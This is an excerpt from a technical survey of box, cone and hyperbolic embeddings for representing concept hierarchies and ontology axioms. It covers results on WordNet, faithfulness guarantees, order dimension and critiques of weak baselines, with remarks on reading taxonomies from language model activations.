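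Even Gumbel boxes are hard to train when there are few axes. In principle, one axis is enough for any tree, because the concepts can be intervals nested inside one another. Dasgupta and colleagues tried this on a random tree of 3,000 concepts, training on the direct links and testing on links that follow from them by transitivity. They scored each answer by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct concept comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. On one axis, the average was 0.058 for Gumbel boxes and 0.015 for blurred ones. On the mammal part of WordNet, with 1,182 concepts, the averages were 0.934 and 0.851. A poor fit can therefore mean that training failed to find a good arrangement of boxes, even where a perfect one exists.

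### Boxes for the axioms of an ontology

An ontology usually contains more than is-a links. It may include statements such as "no mammal is a fish" or "every goldfish lives in some tank". Such statements are called axioms, and description logics are formal languages for writing them. Most work on boxes uses the description logic EL++, the basis of large biomedical ontologies such as the Gene Ontology. EL++ has "and", "some" and a way to declare concepts disjoint, but it lacks "or" and general negation.

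Xiong, Potyka and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Embeddings for EL++ Knowledge Bases*, represent a concept as a box, an individual as a point, and a relation as a map that stretches and shifts each axis. In their method, BoxEL, each kind of axiom becomes a geometric condition:

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Rex is a dog | the point for Rex lies in the dog box |
| every dog is a mammal | the dog box lies inside the mammal box |
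| no mammal is a fish | the two boxes have no overlap |
| every goldfish lives in some tank | the map for "lives in" sends the goldfish box into the tank box |

Earlier methods used balls, but the overlap of two balls is not a ball, so "father" could not equal "male and parent". Each axiom adds a term to the training loss. For "every dog is a mammal", the term is 1 − P(mammal | dog). A small constant is added to every side of a box so that a single point does not count as empty. Xiong and colleagues prove soundness, which means that every axiom holds in the embedding if the total loss reaches zero.

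A map sends each point to exactly one place, which causes trouble when something stands in the same relation to several others. Jackermeier, Chen and Horrocks (2023), in *Dual Box Embeddings for the Description Logic EL++*, show this with a small family ontology in which every child has a mother and a father. An earlier box method, which represents "has parent" as a single shift, is forced to make the mother and father boxes overlap. Their own method, Box²EL, gives each relation r two boxes, a head and a tail, and gives each concept a "bump", a vector that shifts the concepts it is related to. "Every C has the relation r to some D" holds when

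$$\text{Box}(C) + \text{Bump}(D) \subseteq \text{Head}(r) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Box}(D) + \text{Bump}(C) \subseteq \text{Tail}(r)$$

Jackermeier and colleagues withheld a tenth of the axioms in three biomedical ontologies for testing and had each method rank all concepts as candidates for the missing concept in each axiom. With Box²EL, the median rank of the correct concept was 669, 48 and 13 in the three ontologies, compared with 1,662, 272 and 22 for the best of the older methods. Box²EL ranked the correct concept first in only 4 to 16 percent of cases, so it is better at narrowing down the candidates than at identifying the correct one.

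Satisfying the axioms is also a weak requirement, because the boxes may imply much more than the axioms do. In the animal table, wolf and pet don't overlap, so the boxes imply that no wolf is a pet, which is not stated in the ontology. Bourgaux and colleagues call an embedding weakly faithful if everything it makes true is consistent with the ontology, and strongly faithful if everything it makes true follows from the ontology. The claim that no wolf is a pet is compatible with weak faithfulness but violates strong faithfulness. Extending the wolf box down to y = 0.3 would remove the claim.

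Bourgaux and colleagues find that BoxEL is sound but neither weakly nor strongly faithful in general. Box²EL also has a soundness theorem, but it covers only embeddings with zero loss, which requires all the bumps to be zero. In that case, if every goldfish lives in some tank and every wolf lives in some forest, the embedding also implies that every goldfish lives in some forest, an error that becomes more certain as training brings the loss closer to zero.

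Later methods aim for stronger guarantees. *DELE* (2024) reports that TransBox is designed to capture all the logical operations of EL++, and that FaithEL is strongly faithful for general axioms but has no implementation. In *BoxLitE* (2026), Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues provide an implementation for a simpler logic, DL-Lite. They prove that every consistent ontology in this logic has a weakly faithful arrangement of boxes that satisfies everything the ontology implies. They also treat general axioms as constraints that training may not break. Their optimisation problem is convex, so any solution that is best among its neighbours is best overall, and training cannot stall in the ways described above.

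To keep the problem convex, Lourenço and colleagues exclude axioms that begin with a combination, such as "everything that is both a pet and a fish". They also give each concept a second box for its negation, which narrows as the first widens. A point outside both boxes is "unknown", much as in the cone model with polars. Keeping the two boxes apart takes one reserved axis per concept, so WordNet's roughly 82,000 nouns would need at least that many axes.

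### Three boxes that overlap in pairs

If each pair of three boxes overlaps, all three share a common region, however many axes there are. Suppose a club lets a member hold any two of three offices but never all three. Members 1 and 2 are chairs, members 2 and 3 are secretaries, and members 1 and 3 are treasurers. Each pair of offices has a member in common, so their boxes must overlap. The three boxes then share a region, which wrongly implies that a member could hold all three offices.

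Boxes cannot reproduce this pattern of overlaps. On any one axis, take the interval with the largest lower limit and the interval with the smallest upper limit. These two intervals overlap, so the largest lower limit is no greater than the smallest upper limit. Any point between these limits lies in all three intervals. Choosing such a point on every axis gives a point in all three boxes. If the pairwise overlaps have some volume, the common overlap does too, and the model assigns a positive probability to holding all three offices.

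The boxes can still place each member correctly, because the common region may contain no members, but they cannot represent the rule that it must stay empty. Other convex shapes can. For example, three long strips laid across one another in a triangle overlap in pairs and leave a hole in the middle. Bourgaux and colleagues use Helly's theorem to show that convex regions have a similar limit, but in d dimensions it affects only rules that involve more than d + 1 concepts, so adding dimensions weakens it.

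For a readout, the limit depends on the number of directions. Each axis is a direction in activation space, and a box sets a lower and an upper threshold on each. If the readout has more axes than the activations have dimensions, the three boxes may share a point that no activation can reach. The three strips are an example, because they use three directions in a plane, which has only two dimensions.

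### Boxes and language models

Recent work on boxes mostly takes its hierarchy from outside the language model. *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2026) trains each subclass's box to lie inside its superclass's box, and uses the resulting embeddings to predict yeast traits. *TaxoBell* (2026) uses Gaussian boxes to add new concepts to an existing taxonomy.

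*PROMPT2BOX* (2026) comes closer to language model representations. To find the kinds of prompts that language models handle badly, it further trains MPNet, a pretrained text encoder, to turn prompts into boxes. One part of the training loss rewards similarity and another rewards containment, so that a specific prompt can lie inside a more general one. The comparison model uses ordinary vectors and can only treat both relations as similarity, so it loses the information about which prompt is more general. Because the encoder was retrained, the containment is not evidence about MPNet's original vectors. No published work so far appears to fit boxes to the activations of a frozen language model.

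Using many dimensions makes this harder. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that volumes and overlaps approach zero because they are products of many factors. If 90 percent of the dog box lies within the mammal box on each of 50 axes, P(mammal | dog) is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The dog box nearly fits inside the mammal box on every axis, yet by this score almost no dogs are mammals.

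Disjointness has the opposite problem, because two boxes are disjoint if they are separated on just one axis. Two intervals with random end points overlap with probability 2/3, so two random boxes with 50 independent axes overlap only about twice in a billion cases. A readout in which person and pest are disjoint may therefore reflect only chance. Containment is much less likely to arise by chance, since it has to hold on every axis, but a flexible readout can be fitted to produce it.

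A simple alternative is to skip the training and draw the smallest box around a sample of activations for "dog", but this fails on new data. With 100 sampled contexts, a new activation falls within the sampled range on a given axis with probability 99/101. If the 50 axes are independent, it falls inside the whole box only 37 percent of the time. With the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B, nearly every new activation for "dog" would fall outside the box and be classified as something else.

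## Hyperbolic embeddings: distance, depth and entailment cones

Cones and boxes in flat space show which concept falls under which, but they barely constrain the distances between concepts. Hyperbolic embeddings instead represent each concept as a single point and are trained to place related concepts close together and unrelated ones far apart. Hyperbolic space has enough room for every branch of a large taxonomy.

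### Why a tree runs out of room

Suppose every concept in a tree has two children. Then there are 1,024 concepts at level 10, ten steps below the root, and more than a million at level 20. If we draw this tree on a flat sheet, with depth as distance from the centre, level 10 lies on a circle with a circumference of about 63 and level 20 on one of about 126. The space along the circle for each concept therefore shrinks from about 0.06 to 0.0001, and concepts from different branches end up much closer to each other than to their own parents.

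Extra dimensions help only for a while, because the volume of a flat ball in n dimensions grows as rⁿ, while the number of concepts grows exponentially with depth. Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature, and a circle of radius r in it has circumference 2π sinh r, which grows like eʳ. The circumference is about 69,000 at radius 10 and about 1.5 billion at radius 20, so each concept in the example has more room at level 20 than at level 10. In n dimensions, the volume grows like e⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ʳ (*Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning*, 2026).

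Even a small tree can be impossible to embed in flat space without distorting its distances. Katsman and Gilbert (2024), in *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning*, use the example of a root with three children, such as animal with mammal, fish and pet. Each child is one link from animal and two links from the other children. In flat space, mammal and fish can be 2 apart only if they lie on opposite sides of animal, and then pet cannot be opposite both. The best compromise places the children √3 (about 1.73) apart, and adding dimensions does not improve it.

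### Distance in the Poincaré ball

The Poincaré ball is a map of hyperbolic space that squeezes all of it into a ball of radius 1. Distances on the map are misleading, much as they are near the poles on a map of the world, and the true distance between two points u and v is

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

The denominator approaches zero as either point nears the rim, so the rim is infinitely far away. Here are the distances between two points at the same radius whose directions from the centre are at right angles:

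| Radius of both points | Direct distance | Distance through the centre | Direct as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 2.20 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 5.20 | 5.89 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 9.89 | 10.59 | 93% |
| 0.999 | 14.51 | 15.20 | 95% |

In flat space, the direct distance between two points at right angles and equal radius is 71 percent of the distance through the centre, whatever the radius. In a tree, the share for two siblings is 100 percent, because the only path between them runs through their parent. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* that the hyperbolic share approaches 100 percent as the points move outward, however small the angle between them. At right angles, the path through the centre is never more than about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) longer than the direct path, so the difference becomes a smaller fraction of the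 distance as the points move apart.

### Poincaré embeddings

Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, used this distance to embed the WordNet nouns. For each linked pair (u, v), training compares v with concepts that have no link to u, and minimises

$$-\sum_{(u,v)} \log \frac{e^{-d(u,v)}}{\sum_{v' \in N(u)} e^{-d(u,v')}}$$

The paper omits the minus sign. N(u) contains u and the concepts not linked to it. For each true pair, the procedure samples ten of these unlinked concepts at random. The loss falls when v moves closer to u than these concepts are. It does not require unrelated concepts to be arbitrarily far apart, since two separate branches may still be neighbours.

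An ordinary training step would be wrong in this space, because a small move on the map covers a large distance near the rim. Nickel and Kiela therefore multiply the ordinary gradient by

$$\frac{(1-\lVert\theta\rVert^2)^2}{4}$$

where θ is the point being moved. This factor is 0.25 at the centre, 0.009 at radius 0.9 and 0.0001 at radius 0.99. If a step still leaves the ball, the procedure puts the point back just inside it. All points start very close to the centre, and the first ten passes through the data use a tenth of the normal step size, so that the branches can sort themselves by direction before they move outward.

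The data consisted of 82,115 nouns and all 743,241 pairs in the transitive closure. Nickel and Kiela tested each embedding by ranking each of a noun's true partners by distance among all the nouns not linked to that noun. In five dimensions, the average rank was 4.9 for hyperbolic points and 3,542 for flat ones. With 200 dimensions, the flat points improved only to 1,157. On links withheld from training, the average rank was 5.7 for hyperbolic points in five dimensions and 81.5 for flat points in 200.

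The flat baseline was faulty, however. Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, reran the first test with the released code. They report mean average precision, which is 100 percent when every true partner ranks above every unrelated noun:

| Dimensions | Flat, original | Flat, rerun | Poincaré, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 85.6 |
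| 20 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 89.1 |
| 50 | 14.0 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| 200 | 16.8 | 92.2 | 89.3 |

Bansal and Benton nearly reproduced the original flat scores by confining the flat points to a ball of radius 1. Poincaré points must stay inside such a ball, but the restriction serves no purpose for flat points. Nickel and Kiela confirmed that they had regularised the flat points but gave no details. Bansal and Benton did not rerun the test on withheld links.

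Hyperbolic space has a very large advantage in 5 to 20 dimensions and none from about 50 upward, at least for storing WordNet. Language model activations have thousands of dimensions, so a model would not need curvature to hold a taxonomy of this size. *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still cites the original 2017 comparison as showing that two hyperbolic dimensions capture WordNet better than 200 flat ones, although the 2017 results start at five dimensions. A later test of two-dimensional Poincaré embeddings gave an average rank of 90.7 (lower is better), against 1.5 for Bansal and Benton's flat embedding in 200 dimensions.

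### Reading generality from the norm

Because distance is symmetric, it cannot show the direction of an is-a link. Swapping the two members of every training pair at random would produce the same embedding. Nickel and Kiela instead took the direction from the norm, a point's distance from the centre on the map. A point near the centre is fairly close to everything, so a concept with many links tends to settle there. To score the claim that u is a kind of v, they used

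$$-\big(1 + \alpha(\lVert v\rVert - \lVert u\rVert)\big)\, d(u,v), \qquad \alpha = 1000$$

which lowers the score when v lies farther out than u. They compared the scores with human ratings of 2,163 noun pairs, on a scale from 0 to 10, for how far one thing is a type of the other. The rank correlation was 0.512, compared with 0.389 for flat embeddings.

If v is nearer the centre than u by more than 0.001, the bracket in the formula becomes negative and the score rises with distance. With dog at radius 0.9 and mammal and fish both at 0.5, "dog is a fish" would score higher than "dog is a mammal", because fish is farther away. The score makes sense only between points with almost the same norm. Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018) observe in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* that most trained points collapse onto the rim, so many do have almost the same norm.

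The norm is also only a rough guide to depth. Nickel and Kiela (2018), in *Learning Continuous Hierarchies in the Lorentz Model of Hyperbolic Geometry*, measured each concept's depth relative to the depth of its branch. The rank correlation between this relative depth and the norm was about 0.6 for WordNet nouns in ten dimensions and 0.76 for MeSH, a medical thesaurus.

Another experiment in the same paper embedded the email traffic between employees of the energy company Enron. Executives landed near the centre, and the norm tracked rank at least as well as standard measures of network centrality. The norm therefore seems to measure how connected an item is. In the transitive closure of a taxonomy, the most general concepts are also the best connected, but a readout fitted to similarities between activations might place a common word near the centre just because it resembles many others.

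### The Lorentz model

The 2018 paper also moved training to a different map of the same space. In the Lorentz model, a point has one extra coordinate x₀, and all points lie on a bowl-shaped surface in the Minkowski spacetime of the light cones above:

$$-x_0^2 + x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2 = -1, \quad x_0 > 0, \qquad d(x,y) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(x_0y_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_iy_i\right)$$

Points at radius 0.99 and 0.999 look almost identical in the Poincaré ball, but their x₀ values in the hyperboloid model are 99.5 and 999.5. The hyperboloid distance formula has no denominator close to zero, so rounding errors do less damage. The shortest path from a point in a given direction also has a simple formula, so each training step can follow it exactly, whereas the 2017 method approximated it with a straight line.

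On WordNet nouns in two dimensions, the change improved the average rank from 90.7 to 22.8. In ten dimensions the gain was smaller, from 4.0 to 3.0. Bansal and Benton tuned the step size for each method and found almost no difference in ten or more dimensions. They suspect that the earlier gain came from a more thorough search for good training settings.

The large coordinates also slow training, since a point at distance h from the centre needs coordinates of about eʰ. In *Fast and Geometrically Grounded Lorentz Neural Networks*, van der Klis, Chávez Torres and colleagues (2026) prove that the usual linear layer for Lorentz networks, which multiplies the coordinates by a matrix, needs exponentially more training steps as the hierarchy gets deeper. Their proposed layer, based on distances to hyperplanes, avoids this. A readout that uses the older layer could miss a deep hierarchy because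 training stopped too early.

### Hyperbolic entailment cones

Ganea and colleagues wanted the geometry to supply the direction of the hierarchy, which Nickel and Kiela had to add with a score. They attached to each point a cone that opens away from the centre, and counted one concept as falling under another when its point lies in the other's cone. Each cone is symmetric around the line from the centre through its point, and its width depends only on the point's norm. They also required that if y lies in the cone of x, the whole cone of y does too, which makes the relation transitive.

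Nesting limits how wide the cones can be. Ganea and colleagues prove that the angle ψ between the axis and the side of a cone can be at most 90 degrees, and that r sin ψ/(1 − r²) must not increase with the radius r. The widest cones keep this quantity at a constant K, which gives

$$\psi(x) = \arcsin\left(\frac{K(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)}{\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

Near the centre of the ball, the fraction inside the arcsine exceeds 1, so the arcsine is undefined. With K = 0.1, no concept within a radius of 0.099 of the centre can have a cone. The root of a taxonomy should contain everything, so it belongs at the centre, but no cone covers more than half the ball. Ganea and colleagues removed the root of WordNet from their data.

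The seven animal concepts fit into two dimensions with K = 0.1, if animal moves slightly off-centre:

| Concept | Radius | Direction | Angle ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.1 | 0° | 81.9° |
| mammal | 0.5 | 4° | 8.6° |
| pet | 0.5 | 0° | 8.6° |
| fish | 0.5 | −4° | 8.6° |
| wolf | 0.99 | 6° | 0.1° |
| dog | 0.99 | 2° | 0.1° |
| goldfish | 0.99 | −2° | 0.1° |

At the rim, the mammal cone covers directions from about 1.1° to 6.9°, the pet cone from −2.9° to 2.9°, and the fish cone from −6.9° to −1.1°. The mammal and fish cones are therefore disjoint, which is impossible for cones in an order embedding. The pet cone overlaps both, and dog lies in its overlap with the mammal cone.

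The inclusions still don't fully determine the distances, since turning wolf from 6° to 4° brings it closer to dog without changing any inclusion. But they constrain the distances more than in an order embedding. Dog must stay within 2.9° of the directions of both mammal and pet, so two parents that share a member must be near each other, or one of them must be much closer to the centre.

The penalty for placing v under u is the angle by which v misses the cone:

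$$E(u,v) = \max\big(0,\ \Xi(u,v) - \psi(u)\big)$$

Here Ξ(u, v) is the angle at u between the axis of u's cone and the shortest path to v. For dog under mammal, this angle is 6.0°, less than 8.6°, so the penalty is 0. For dog under fish, it is 17.9°, and the penalty is 9.2°. Placing mammal under dog gives a penalty of almost 180°, because mammal lies behind the dog cone. Training uses the same kind of margin loss as order embeddings.

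For their experiments, Ganea and colleagues split the WordNet pairs into basic links, the smallest set from which all the others follow, and 578,477 non-basic ones. Training always included the basic links and between 0 and 50 percent of the others. The test used non-basic pairs withheld from training, together with ten times as many false pairs. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were as follows in ten dimensions:

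| Method | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat points with added norm score | 29.4 | 75.4 | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Poincaré points with added norm score | 28.9 | 71.4 | 82.0 | 85.3 |
| Order embeddings | 43.0 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 84.1 |
| Flat cones of the new kind | 31.3 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 81.6 |
| Hyperbolic cones | 32.2 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 94.4 |

Every test pair follows from the basic links by transitivity, so a program that followed the links upward would score 100 in every column. When trained on the basic links alone, all the embeddings do badly, though order embeddings do best. The hyperbolic cones are transitive by construction, but that only helps if each point lies inside its parent's cone. Small misses probably add up over a chain of ten links. The cones beat the other methods only when the training data includes examples of long-range pairs.

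It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from curvature. Ganea and colleagues started the hyperbolic cones from a trained Poincaré embedding, scaled by a factor of 0.7 to move the points away from the edge. The flat cones did as well as the hyperbolic ones when they also started from a Poincaré embedding. This suggests a good initial layout matters more than the space in which training finishes.

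Le, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings*, moved the cones to the Lorentz model and fitted them to is-a pairs extracted automatically from text with patterns like "Y such as X". These pairs are noisy. In one loop, an area was a kind of spot, a spot a kind of commercial, a commercial a kind of promotion and a promotion a kind of area, because "spot" and "area" have several meanings. Nested cones cannot represent such a loop among four distinct points, so the fitted cones must violate at least one of the pairs. This is useful for cleaning up a taxonomy, but it could be a drawback in an audit of a language model, because the cones would show a consistent order even if the model's own categories were inconsistent.

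### Low distortion and its price in precision

A tree can be drawn in the hyperbolic plane without any training. De Sa and colleagues build on a construction that Rik Sarkar published in 2011:

1. Put the root at the centre and its children at equal angles on a circle around it.
2. Pick a child and apply a hyperbolic reflection that moves it to the centre. Reflections leave all distances unchanged.
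3. Place that child's own children on a circle around it, evenly spaced and away from their parent, and reflect everything back.
4. Repeat for every concept.

All links have the same length τ. Making τ longer pushes the points outward, where paths between branches behave more like paths in a tree. To keep the worst-case distortion of distances below a factor of 1 + ε, it is enough to set

$$\tau = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} \cdot 2\log\frac{\deg_{\max}}{\pi/2}$$

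where deg_max is the largest number of links at any concept. Any tree therefore fits into two dimensions as accurately as we like, whereas flat space cannot achieve this with any number of dimensions.

Embedding deep trees in hyperbolic space requires high numerical precision. In a tree where every concept has two children and one parent, a distortion of at most 10 percent needs links about 14 units long. A concept ten levels down is then 142 units from the centre, and its gap to the rim of the Poincaré ball is about 3 × 10⁻⁶². In double precision, the gap rounds to zero beyond a distance of about 37 units, which is less than three levels down. De Sa and colleagues show that the number of bits must grow in proportion to the longest path in the tree, but only with the logarithm of the number of children, so long chains need more bits than broad, shallow taxonomies. The Lorentz model has the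 same problem, because its coordinates become enormous instead.

For WordNet, the construction reached a mean average precision of 0.989 in two dimensions, using almost 500 bits per number. With ten dimensions, 32 bits were enough. De Sa and colleagues first reduced WordNet to a tree, which left out 1,461 of its 75,834 direct links. The omitted links give concepts a second parent, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence of how well the construction handles concepts such as dog, which have more than one.

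Sonthalia and Gilbert (2020), in *Tree! I am no Tree! I am a Low Dimensional Hyperbolic Embedding*, build a tree directly from a table of distances and use Sarkar's construction only if someone needs coordinates. Their method was more than 10,000 times faster than gradient training and gave better results in most cases. If the distances come from a tree, the method recovers it exactly. But it also returns a tree for any other table of distances, including distances between random vectors, so its output should be tested against the same nulls as any other readout.

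### Weak baselines in hyperbolic graph learning

Comparisons of hyperbolic and flat neural networks for graphs have had a problem much like the one with WordNet. Katsman and Gilbert examined an influential set of benchmarks in which hyperbolic networks had clearly beaten flat ones, and found two lines of code that forced the flat network's inputs into a ball of radius 1. They removed the lines and reran the flat network on the Disease dataset, whose graph is a perfect tree. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the flat network's score for predicting links rose from 72.6 to 98.7, compared with 98.4 for the best hyperbolic network.

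The repaired network uses only the features attached to each node, not the graph, so the benchmark could not show whether hyperbolic geometry helps to represent a tree. The correction raised the flat network's score at classifying nodes in the Disease dataset from 28.8 to 80.3, but the best hyperbolic network still did better, at 96.0.

Katsman and Gilbert also built a fairer test, a tree of 1,111 nodes with ten children per parent and random features that carry no information about the tree. On predicting links, a hyperbolic network scored 68.4, a flat graph network 55.5 and a flat network without the graph 54.4. They then let each child inherit part of its parent's features. Once that share reached 0.4, the flat network without the graph solved the task easily.

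A language model's activations probably resemble the second case, since Sakata and colleagues recovered parents from them with flat linear maps. The curvature of a hyperbolic readout may therefore contribute nothing when the readout recovers a taxonomy from such activations. Fitting a flat readout with the same number of dimensions and equally careful tuning would test this.

The hyperbolic language models that Patil and colleagues survey do not help to answer this question, because their developers either built them in hyperbolic space or fine-tuned existing models to use it. Hierarchy encoders do not help either, because they are text encoders retrained with a loss that rewards placing general terms near the centre and specific ones near the rim.

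## Which hierarchies each shape can represent

When a trained embedding scores badly, the cause may be the shape, the number of dimensions or the training. Mathematicians have partly answered which it is, without training any embeddings, by working out how many coordinates a partial order needs.

### Order dimension

Suppose we rank all the concepts from specific to general, several times over, and let one concept fall under another when it comes earlier in every ranking. The order dimension is the smallest number of rankings that reproduces a given partial order exactly. The mathematicians Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced it in 1941. Two rankings are enough for the seven animal concepts:

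- wolf, dog, mammal, goldfish, pet, fish, animal
- goldfish, fish, dog, pet, wolf, mammal, animal

Dog comes before pet in both rankings, so dog falls under pet. Dog comes before goldfish only in the first ranking, so neither falls under the other. A single ranking would relate every pair, so this hierarchy needs two rankings and its order dimension is 2.

*Containment Graphs, Posets, and Related Classes of Graphs* (Golumbic and Scheinerman, 2019) also gives an equivalent definition, which replaces the rankings with coordinates that we compare one by one. That is an order embedding, so the order dimension is the smallest number of coordinates that an exact order embedding needs. We used four coordinates for the animals earlier, but two are enough.

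### Boxes as order embeddings with twice the coordinates

Box a lies inside box b when its lower limits are at least as high and its upper limits at least as low. Changing the sign of the upper limits turns this into a single comparison:

$$a \subseteq b \iff a_i^- \ge b_i^- \text{ and } a_i^+ \le b_i^+ \text{ for every } i$$
$$\phantom{a \subseteq b} \iff (a^-, -a^+) \ge (b^-, -b^+) \text{ in all } 2d \text{ coordinates}$$

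Boxes with d axes are therefore order embeddings with 2d coordinates. Golumbic and Scheinerman prove the converse by using half of the coordinates as lower limits and getting the upper limits by subtracting the other half from a number large enough that no box is empty. So an order fits into boxes with d axes exactly when its order dimension is at most 2d.

The seven animals, with an order dimension of 2, need only one axis. In the last column, the second coordinate is 10 minus the upper limit:

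| Concept | Interval | Point in an order embedding |
|---|---|---|
| animal | [0, 10] | (0, 0) |
| mammal | [0, 5] | (0, 5) |
| fish | [6, 10] | (6, 0) |
| pet | [2, 8] | (2, 2) |
| wolf | [1, 3] | (1, 7) |
| dog | [4, 5] | (4, 5) |
| goldfish | [6, 7] | (6, 3) |

Both columns reproduce all eleven inclusions and no others, but they differ on mammal and fish. In the order embedding, the two cones overlap at (6, 5) and everywhere beyond it. As an interval, that point would run from 6 to 5, which is empty. Boxes can represent disjointness because they add one rule, that a lower limit cannot exceed the upper limit.

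Vilnis and colleagues call their boxes "strictly more general" than order embeddings in any dimension. Their proof relies on the failure of the distributive law for boxes, so it concerns the meets and joins computed from the geometry. For representing inclusions alone, boxes have no advantage over order embeddings that use equally many numbers. Their WordNet results are consistent with this: boxes with 50 axes classified 92.2 percent of the test pairs correctly, and probabilistic cones with 100 coordinates classified 91.7 percent correctly. The gap was wider on photo captions, where the task was to predict degrees of overlap. For phrases containing words absent from training, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.900 for boxes and 0.854 for cones.

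Disjointness can require many more axes than the order does. An example is ten pairs of opposites, such as wild and tame or large and small, where each concept overlaps with every other except its opposite. None of the twenty concepts falls under another, so intervals of equal length on one axis can represent their order. Separating the opposites takes ten axes, because one axis can separate only one pair. If wild ends before tame begins, and large ends before small begins, then large must extend past the end of wild, because some tame animals are large. Small begins even later, so it cannot overlap wild, even though some wild animals, such as mice, are small. *Boxicity and Poset Dimension* (2010) describes a pattern of overlaps among n concepts that needs n/2 axes, although an order relating the overlapping pairs has dimension 2.

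### Trees on a line

As noted above, nested intervals on one axis can hold any rooted tree. To construct them, start at the root and walk around the tree, finishing each child's branch before moving on to the next child. Count every arrival at a concept and every departure from it, and let the concept's interval run from the first number to the second. For the animals without pet, this gives:

- animal [1, 12]
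- mammal [2, 7], containing dog [3, 4] and wolf [5, 6]
- fish [8, 11], containing goldfish [9, 10]

A depth-first walk through a tree can give each concept an interval if a counter advances every time the walk arrives at a concept or leaves it for the last time. The walk visits all of a concept's descendants between those two counts, so their intervals lie inside its own, while siblings get separate intervals. For a tree of 82,115 nouns, the count ends at 164,230, so two 18-bit numbers per noun store every inclusion exactly. The two-dimensional hyperbolic construction for WordNet used almost 500 bits per number. It needed that precision to represent distances rather than the tree's order, which requires no curvature.

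An order embedding needs only two coordinates to represent the order of a tree of any size. Ganea and colleagues object that the capacity of order embeddings grows only linearly with the number of dimensions, which applies to the room available for keeping regions apart. For example, when a walk through the tree places the concepts along a line, the last mammal it visits is next to the first fish, although the two are in different branches.

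Nested intervals can also have hyperbolic distances. Yang and Chen (2025), in *RegD*, work with balls in flat space. They prove that a ball with centre c and radius r behaves exactly like a point in a hyperbolic space with one more dimension if we measure the distance between two balls as

$$d = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert c_1 - c_2\rVert^2 + (r_1 - r_2)^2}{2 r_1 r_2}\right)$$

An interval is a one-dimensional ball, so the tree above is also a set of points in the hyperbolic plane. The distance between dog and wolf is 2.9, which is 82 percent of the distance through mammal. In a tree, it would be 100 percent. Shrinking the dog and wolf intervals to a tenth of their length around the same midpoints raises the figure to 91 percent and leaves the inclusions unchanged. Yang and Chen combine this distance with a second measure that tracks containment, and report better results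 than earlier methods on both hierarchies and ontologies.

### When several parents become expensive

Anabalón and colleagues count 2,213 nouns with more than one direct parent among WordNet's 82,115. Nouns below them inherit the additional ancestors, so 21,524 nouns, about a quarter, have more than one path to the root. Reducing the graph to a tree removes few links but changes the ancestors of many nouns.

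Representing concepts with several parents can require many dimensions, though the dog and goldfish example does not. Suppose that each of ten apartment buildings bans a different one of ten species. The twenty concepts are the ten species and the ten categories "allowed in building 1", "allowed in building 2" and so on. Each species falls under nine of the categories.

In an order embedding, hamsters, which building 1 bans, must have a smaller value than "allowed in building 1" on at least one coordinate. Rabbits, which building 2 bans, cannot use the same coordinate. If they did, the values h and r of the two species and b₁ and b₂ of the two categories would have to satisfy

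$$h < b_1 \le r < b_2 \le h$$

because rabbits fall under the first category and hamsters under the second. No number is smaller than itself, so each species needs its own coordinate and the order dimension is at least 10. Ten coordinates are also enough. Mathematicians call this the standard example, and with n species and n buildings its dimension is n for any n from 3 up. No fixed number of dimensions is therefore enough for every DAG.

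Boxes need half as many axes as an order embedding needs coordinates, so five here. Five is the most that any twenty concepts can need, since Golumbic and Scheinerman show that n concepts never need more than n/4 axes, rounded up. For 82,115 nouns, that limit is 20,529. Deciding whether an order fits into a given number of axes is NP-complete when that number is two or more, so no known method is fast in every case. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that an order does not fit.

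Curved shapes also have limits. Light cones, as described above, cannot represent every finite order. Suzuki and colleagues argue that hyperbolic entailment cones are unsuitable for graphs in which the numbers of ancestors and descendants both grow exponentially. Hyperbolic space widens away from the centre, so there is plenty of room for a point's descendants, but its ancestors must fit in the narrow region between it and the centre.

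### A comparison across types of graph

These results concern the best possible arrangement, which training may not find. *Capacity and Bias of Learned Geometric Embeddings for Directed Graphs* (Boratko, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested how well embeddings can store a graph when trained on all of it. The study generated more than 500 graphs with 8,192 nodes each, from five families that included balanced trees, irregular trees and imitations of citation networks. It also used real graphs, including the 4,017 concepts under "animal" in WordNet, with either the 4,051 direct links or the 29,795 links of the transitive closure.

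Every method got the same budget of 8, 32 or 128 numbers per node, so a box with 8 numbers had four axes. Boratko and colleagues tuned each method separately and scored its links over all pairs of nodes, which avoids the choice of false test pairs. With 8 numbers per node, the results depended on the graph:

- Hyperbolic points did best on both kinds of tree when the graph contained only direct links.
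- Boxes had the highest average score on everything else, including the transitive closures of the same trees.
- Ordinary vectors did much worse than either.

Hyperbolic points probably represent transitive closures poorly because distance does not distinguish ancestors from siblings. Dog is two links from both its ancestor animal and its sibling wolf. The hyperbolic score included a term for the direction of a link, but the method still represented closures poorly.

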